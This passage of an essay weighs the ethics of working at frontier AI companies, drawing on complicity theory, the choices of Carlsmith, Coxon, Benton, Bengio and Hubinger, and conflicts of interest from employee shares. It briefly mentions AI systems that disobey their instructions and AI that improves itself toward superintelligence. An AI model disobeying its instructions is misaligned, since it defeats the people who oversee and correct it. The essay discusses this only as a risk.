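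Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give more weight to what a person contributes. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they judge complicity by how bad the main wrong is, how much the person's contribution matters to it, how freely and knowingly she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. In the hospital case, an engineer who made the training run faster and wanted to beat the rival would have a lot to answer for. A tester who argued against the early release would have much less to answer for, though her work may have made the model easier to sell, and the cook in the staff canteen would have almost nothing to answer for.

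Lepora and Goodin also think contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the right thing to do. In 1994, people who had carried out the genocide in Rwanda took control of refugee camps in Zaire and diverted aid. Some sections of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while others kept treating patients. Those who stayed knew they were helping murderers, but they were also saving refugees' lives.

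All of this assumes that the company is doing wrong. If Anthropic really lowers the risk to everyone, and does so permissibly, its staff have no wrong to be complicit in. Nor are they complicit in wrongly risking extinction if the sceptics are right that the danger is tiny. An AI engineer would then be no more complicit than a car designer, although both would have to take ordinary care. Staff who put the danger at 10% or more can't use this defence.

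### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith took his job at Anthropic even though he estimated a double-digit percentage chance of catastrophe. In the post announcing the move, he wrote that everyone who works there should face the fact that the company might play an important part in such a catastrophe.

He thinks, though he isn't sure, that Anthropic does more good than harm. Frontier companies can do useful things that others can't easily do, such as studying the most capable models, showing the public how those models misbehave, and setting an example for the industry. He believes that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by contributing to the AI race.

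But he would not necessarily refuse to work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good. He accepts that an employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. He thinks there are exceptions, such as safety researchers he knows at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. Lepora and Goodin could agree, if the researchers' own contribution was good enough. Kutz's principle would make it harder for the researchers to separate their work from what the company does with it.

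Carlsmith also discusses several objections:

- Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight but thinks the work is still worth trying.
- People who want to slow AI down may be able to do more from outside. He replies that the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, and that companies can help to slow things down by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.
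- Too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic, which may lead them to think alike and make them reluctant to criticise it. He accepts that he is making this problem worse.
- A job at Anthropic might limit what he can say. He agreed with the company that it must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can otherwise write freely.

### Why others left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company in a race would come under pressure to cut corners. In his resignation post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that trying to solve alignment at top speed "should require extraordinary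 confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

This standard is much higher than the one Carlsmith used for himself. But Coxon was writing about a company's decision to race, while Carlsmith was explaining his own decision to take a job. Carlsmith also thinks a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he contributed more directly to what he feared than someone who, like Carlsmith, works on a model's character.

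Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, was gentler about his former colleagues. He wrote that many of them want to do what is right but feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He moved to METR because he doubts that governments will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He thinks even keeping AI progress at its present speed would be a win.

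In October, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. For years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe the work he loved was harmless, and he suspects others are doing the same. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship.

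Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. In his public reply to Coxon, he said that Anthropic was trying its best and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, not about present models. He did not set out a full argument for staying, but his remarks suggest a reason. If the worst danger is still ahead, someone whose job is to look for flaws in Anthropic's safety work may be most useful inside the company before that danger arrives. But his remarks also suggest a time to reconsider, because he added that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

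### Facts and principles

These people agree that the danger is not negligible and that no company has solved alignment. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also says today's methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*.

Some of their disagreements are about facts. Carlsmith expects that people inside Anthropic can influence what it does, while Bengio thinks that the race mostly overrides them. They might settle this by looking at how often safety staff have delayed a model or changed how a company used it. They also differ on what leaving achieves. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and WLRN describes it as one reason Congress came under pressure to act. That is far more influence than most researchers have in their jobs. But the first dramatic resignation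 gets much more attention than the fiftieth, and if all the worried staff leave, only people who aren't worried remain at the company.

Even if everyone accepted the same facts, other disagreements would remain, including how sure people must be before they take part. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has written that this work probably reduces the danger but has about a 25% chance of being a terrible mistake. Someone who only compares expected results can accept those odds. Coxon's demand for extraordinary confidence would rule out taking part at those odds if it applied to individuals as well as companies.

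People also disagree about whether taking part matters in itself. Suppose a researcher is convinced that leaving would slightly raise the risk, because someone less careful would replace her. Carlsmith's reasoning would favour staying. A follower of Kutz might still leave because she doesn't want to take part, whatever difference she makes. That is a respectable reason, but leaving would do more to protect her conscience than the hospital.

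### Does owning shares distort judgement?

Most frontier companies pay staff partly in shares, so people who decide to delay a model can lose a lot of money. If a safety evaluator owns $4 million of shares and a warning from her would cut their price by 10%, speaking up would cost her $400,000. The price can also rise, as Anthropic's did when it announced its six-week delay, but she can't count on that.

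A reader of Carlsmith's post told him that anyone who helps assess Claude should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if they found it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for now. He cited what he could give to charity, as well as his own security, his freedom to choose other work and his family. He said he would keep thinking about it and might give the shares up later.

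Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of the shares hardly affected his decisions. He thought other pressures were much stronger, such as wanting to keep a respected job and spending all day with people who share the same views. The reader answered that people often don't notice what influences them, and that honest people are most likely to fool themselves when the evidence is unclear, as it nearly always is with AI risk.

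Some employees plan to give most of their shares away. Anthropic matches early employees' gifts three to one, on up to half of their shares, so a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million for charity. Giving the shares away makes the motive more admirable but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a person who believes that her shares will save thousands of lives has a strong reason to hope the price stays high.

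Coxon's case avoids some of these doubts. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested, but it doesn't show that he is right. Owning shares doesn't show that Carlsmith and Hubinger are wrong either, and an employee who argues for an expensive delay may be more likely to persuade colleagues if she also stands to lose money.

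American federal judges may not hear a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it. The rule applies even to honest judges, because the public can't tell which judges would be influenced by their shares. An AI company could avoid the same conflict of interest by paying only cash to everyone who decides whether a model is safe to train or release. If the cash were worth as much as the shares it replaced, the company could keep its safety staff independent and still hire good people. Cash-only pay should cover senior executives too, because they own the most shares and have the most power over the decision.
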